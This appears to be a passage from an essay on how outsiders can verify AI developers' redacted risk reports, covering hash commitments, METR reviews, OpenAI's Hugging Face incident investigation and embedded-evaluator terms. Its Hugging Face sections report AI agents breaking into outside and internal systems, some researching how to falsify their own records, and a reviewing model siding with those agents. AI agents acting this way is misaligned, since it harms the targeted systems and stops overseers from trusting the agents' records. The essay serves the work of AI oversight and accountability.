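A matching hash proves that the text existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the text is accurate or that its author will release it. An author predicting the answers to three yes-or-no questions could also publish a hash for each of the eight possible sets of answers, then reveal only the text that turned out to be right. Readers should therefore ask how many hashes the author has published and whether the author promised to reveal every text.

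Hash commitments would suit risk reports well. If a developer published a hash of each passage it removed, a court that later obtained the full report could tell whether anyone had changed those passages. A developer could also publish one hash for each safety test before running any of them. Outsiders would then know how many results to expect without knowing what the tests were, so the developer could not drop bad results unnoticed.

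### Asking a reviewer to look

When a claim depends on many documents or on access to a secret model, a developer can show the evidence to a reviewer, who reports whether it supports the claim. Readers then have to trust the reviewer's skill and honesty and assume that the reviewer saw enough of the evidence, whereas mathematicians could accept a machine-checked proof without trusting the company behind it.

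Suppose a claim seems equally likely to be true or false, and a reviewer would approve 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Approval raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 83%. But if the developer quietly asks five such reviewers, who judge independently, and names only one who approved, the approval raises the probability only to 60%. This is because a true claim is almost certain to get at least one approval, and a false claim gets one 67% of the time. The developer can avoid this doubt by naming the reviewer before the review begins.

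Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information, which can make their assessments less rigorous. They add that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

The most prominent outside reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR once said, in *Clarifying METR’s auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

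METR (2025) read the full text of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, and judged the redactions justified on balance. Readers who trusted METR thereby learned something about passages they could not see. The following March, METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later sabotage report on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the reasons given in public.

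A reviewer's approval is more credible if the reviewer sometimes withholds it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report.

But evidence can escape this kind of scrutiny when a developer summarises it instead of redacting it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the nonprofit METR noted that the report it reviewed relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and a survey about how the company used its models. Anthropic had summarised the results and had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. METR did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. A summary may hide as much as a redaction, but reviewers can at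 least see where text has been redacted.

### The review of the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

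OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. None of the investigators' seven questions covered OpenAI's planned remedies. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. On the third visit, the investigators learned that a recurring name, which they had thought referred to a phase of a project, belonged to an agent that had organised much of the activity.

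Many transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was supposed to assess. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published review. A private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in public, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI cited intellectual property both for this limit and for removing some context about how the main model was trained and used. That context may have been essential, because the details of a model's training can help explain what it did even when they are trade secrets. A few weeks earlier, METR had called for investigations into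 the "motives" behind such misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

METR tried to make the redactions less damaging by stating at the top of the review that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar statement about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers have the reviewer's word that nothing else important is missing, but they cannot check it.

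No such statement can make up for changes in wording, because readers cannot tell which sentences used to have a different emphasis, whereas a redaction can leave a visible gap. After comments from OpenAI, the investigators also edited the review's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected their judgement in drafting and redacting, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

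OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the review independent. One reader objected, in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the website LessWrong, that no other industry would use that word for a report the company could redact. The reader wanted investigators to get the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. Others pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return when their access proved inadequate, and that the result was much better than the company's own account alone.

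The review reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had researched how to falsify their own records, so OpenAI evidently did not use its powers to remove everything embarrassing. The review also describes its own limits well enough for readers to judge how far to trust it, but it gives no assurance about events outside the dates OpenAI chose.

### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

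According to The Next Web, Anthropic had a copy of its Mythos 5 model review a draft section of its August 2026 risk report. The company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

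The model's review called the section candid and largely faithful, but "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models were aligned. It said Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

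Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it did not restore the incident. Outsiders therefore know that something important is missing and that a reader with access thought part of it could be published, which is more than they would have learned from an ordinary redaction.

An AI reviewer has an advantage when a company fears leaks, because it can read everything and the company can delete the copy afterwards. But Anthropic had trained this reviewer, chosen its instructions and decided whether anyone would see the result. Its praise is therefore weak evidence, but its criticism is stronger because a biased reviewer would more likely have been too kind than too harsh, as the investigators at OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

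The same risk report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with human contractors, about 133 million exchanges in all. Anthropic found no clear misuse when it looked back. Its February risk report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and in August the company raised its assessment of the earlier danger from very low to low. A review of documents could easily miss a problem like this, because a reviewer who only compares a report with what the company knows will not find what the company has overlooked. An outsider who can explore the company's systems and talk to its staff has a better chance of finding it.

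### Who controls what evaluators publish

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies admit such evaluators and said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". That month more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter proposing minimum conditions for this work. According to Reuters, they asked that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access to the laboratories and be protected from retaliation.

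Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, the companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets in their reports or take them to rivals. One source said the companies were considering having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

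Companies could protect secrets by having a colleague present when staff speak to an evaluator and by barring evaluators from reviewing other companies, but both measures would make reviews less useful. Staff are less likely to speak frankly while a colleague is listening. An evaluator who sees several companies can notice when one has unusually poor safeguards, as METR could when it assessed four companies for its Frontier Risk Report.

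Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operated. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both companies could still exert a good deal of control under these policies. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

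Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have wanted to pressure the companies. If so, they may have succeeded, though one source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already changed by 8 October, before the story came out.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms that were closer to Amodei's promise, at least for one evaluator. Reuters describes three levels.

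| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge | None |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

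Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findabout risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. The day before, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. In a statement carried by Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised that its report would describe the limits of its access.

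These terms are clearly better than those of the Hugging Face review. If METR says that a redaction hides something important, readers can trust the rest of the report less, so Anthropic has a reason not to remove too much. SecureBio is in a weaker position because it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where secrecy is easiest to justify, and Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards, which encourages good work but could also lead SecureBio to be lenient.

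METR has since published several assessments. Its *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October, METR reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI at least let outsiders announce that its safeguards had weaknesses.

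### What the developer still controls

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom banking regulators station inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is freer to disclose its findings than bank inspectors, who usually must keep most of theirs confidential. But Anthropic chose METR and is not obliged by the announced terms to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

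Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards, this control over access could give laboratories leverage over what evaluators report. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, which removes one conflict of interest. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it does accept access to models and free use of them from developers, and it used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face review. A nonprofit with other donors could do without the free use, but it cannot assess an unreleased model unless the developer grants access.

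Confidentiality can also stop evaluators from correcting false impressions. METR tells its staff not to comment on laboratories on the basis of non-public information. Outside official communications, they should avoid even saying that no laboratory is close to having a particular ability. The rule is sensible, because a casual remark could reveal what a secret model can do. But if a company exaggerates or plays down its progress, evaluators who know better may have to keep quiet until METR publishes a report.

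Each additional evaluator is another possible source of a leak. In August, the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models earlier in the year and had later probed its computer systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer can therefore have a genuine security reason for limiting access, even if doing so also spares it criticism.

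The hardest disagreements will be over information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. METR's access to Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture. Architecture is commercially valuable, but it can also affect whether a model reasons in words that people can read, and therefore how easily people could notice it planning something harmful. Lawyers may legitimately need privacy to advise a company after an accident, yet their files may contain the most candid account of what went wrong. METR can report these exclusions, but not whether the missing information would have changed its conclusions.

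No outside body settles such disputes under the voluntary arrangements. The White House accord that six companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. On 13 October, in a separate letter from the one on evaluators, about 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually be public, because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* also reports that two days earlier the Trump administration had lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AISI early access to their models, which shows that governments can cut off a reviewer's access.

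Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. According to The Next Web, the trust had not demanded one when the August report came out. An outside auditor could review the incident that Claude wanted Anthropic to describe and say whether the redaction protected a secret or only the company's reputation.
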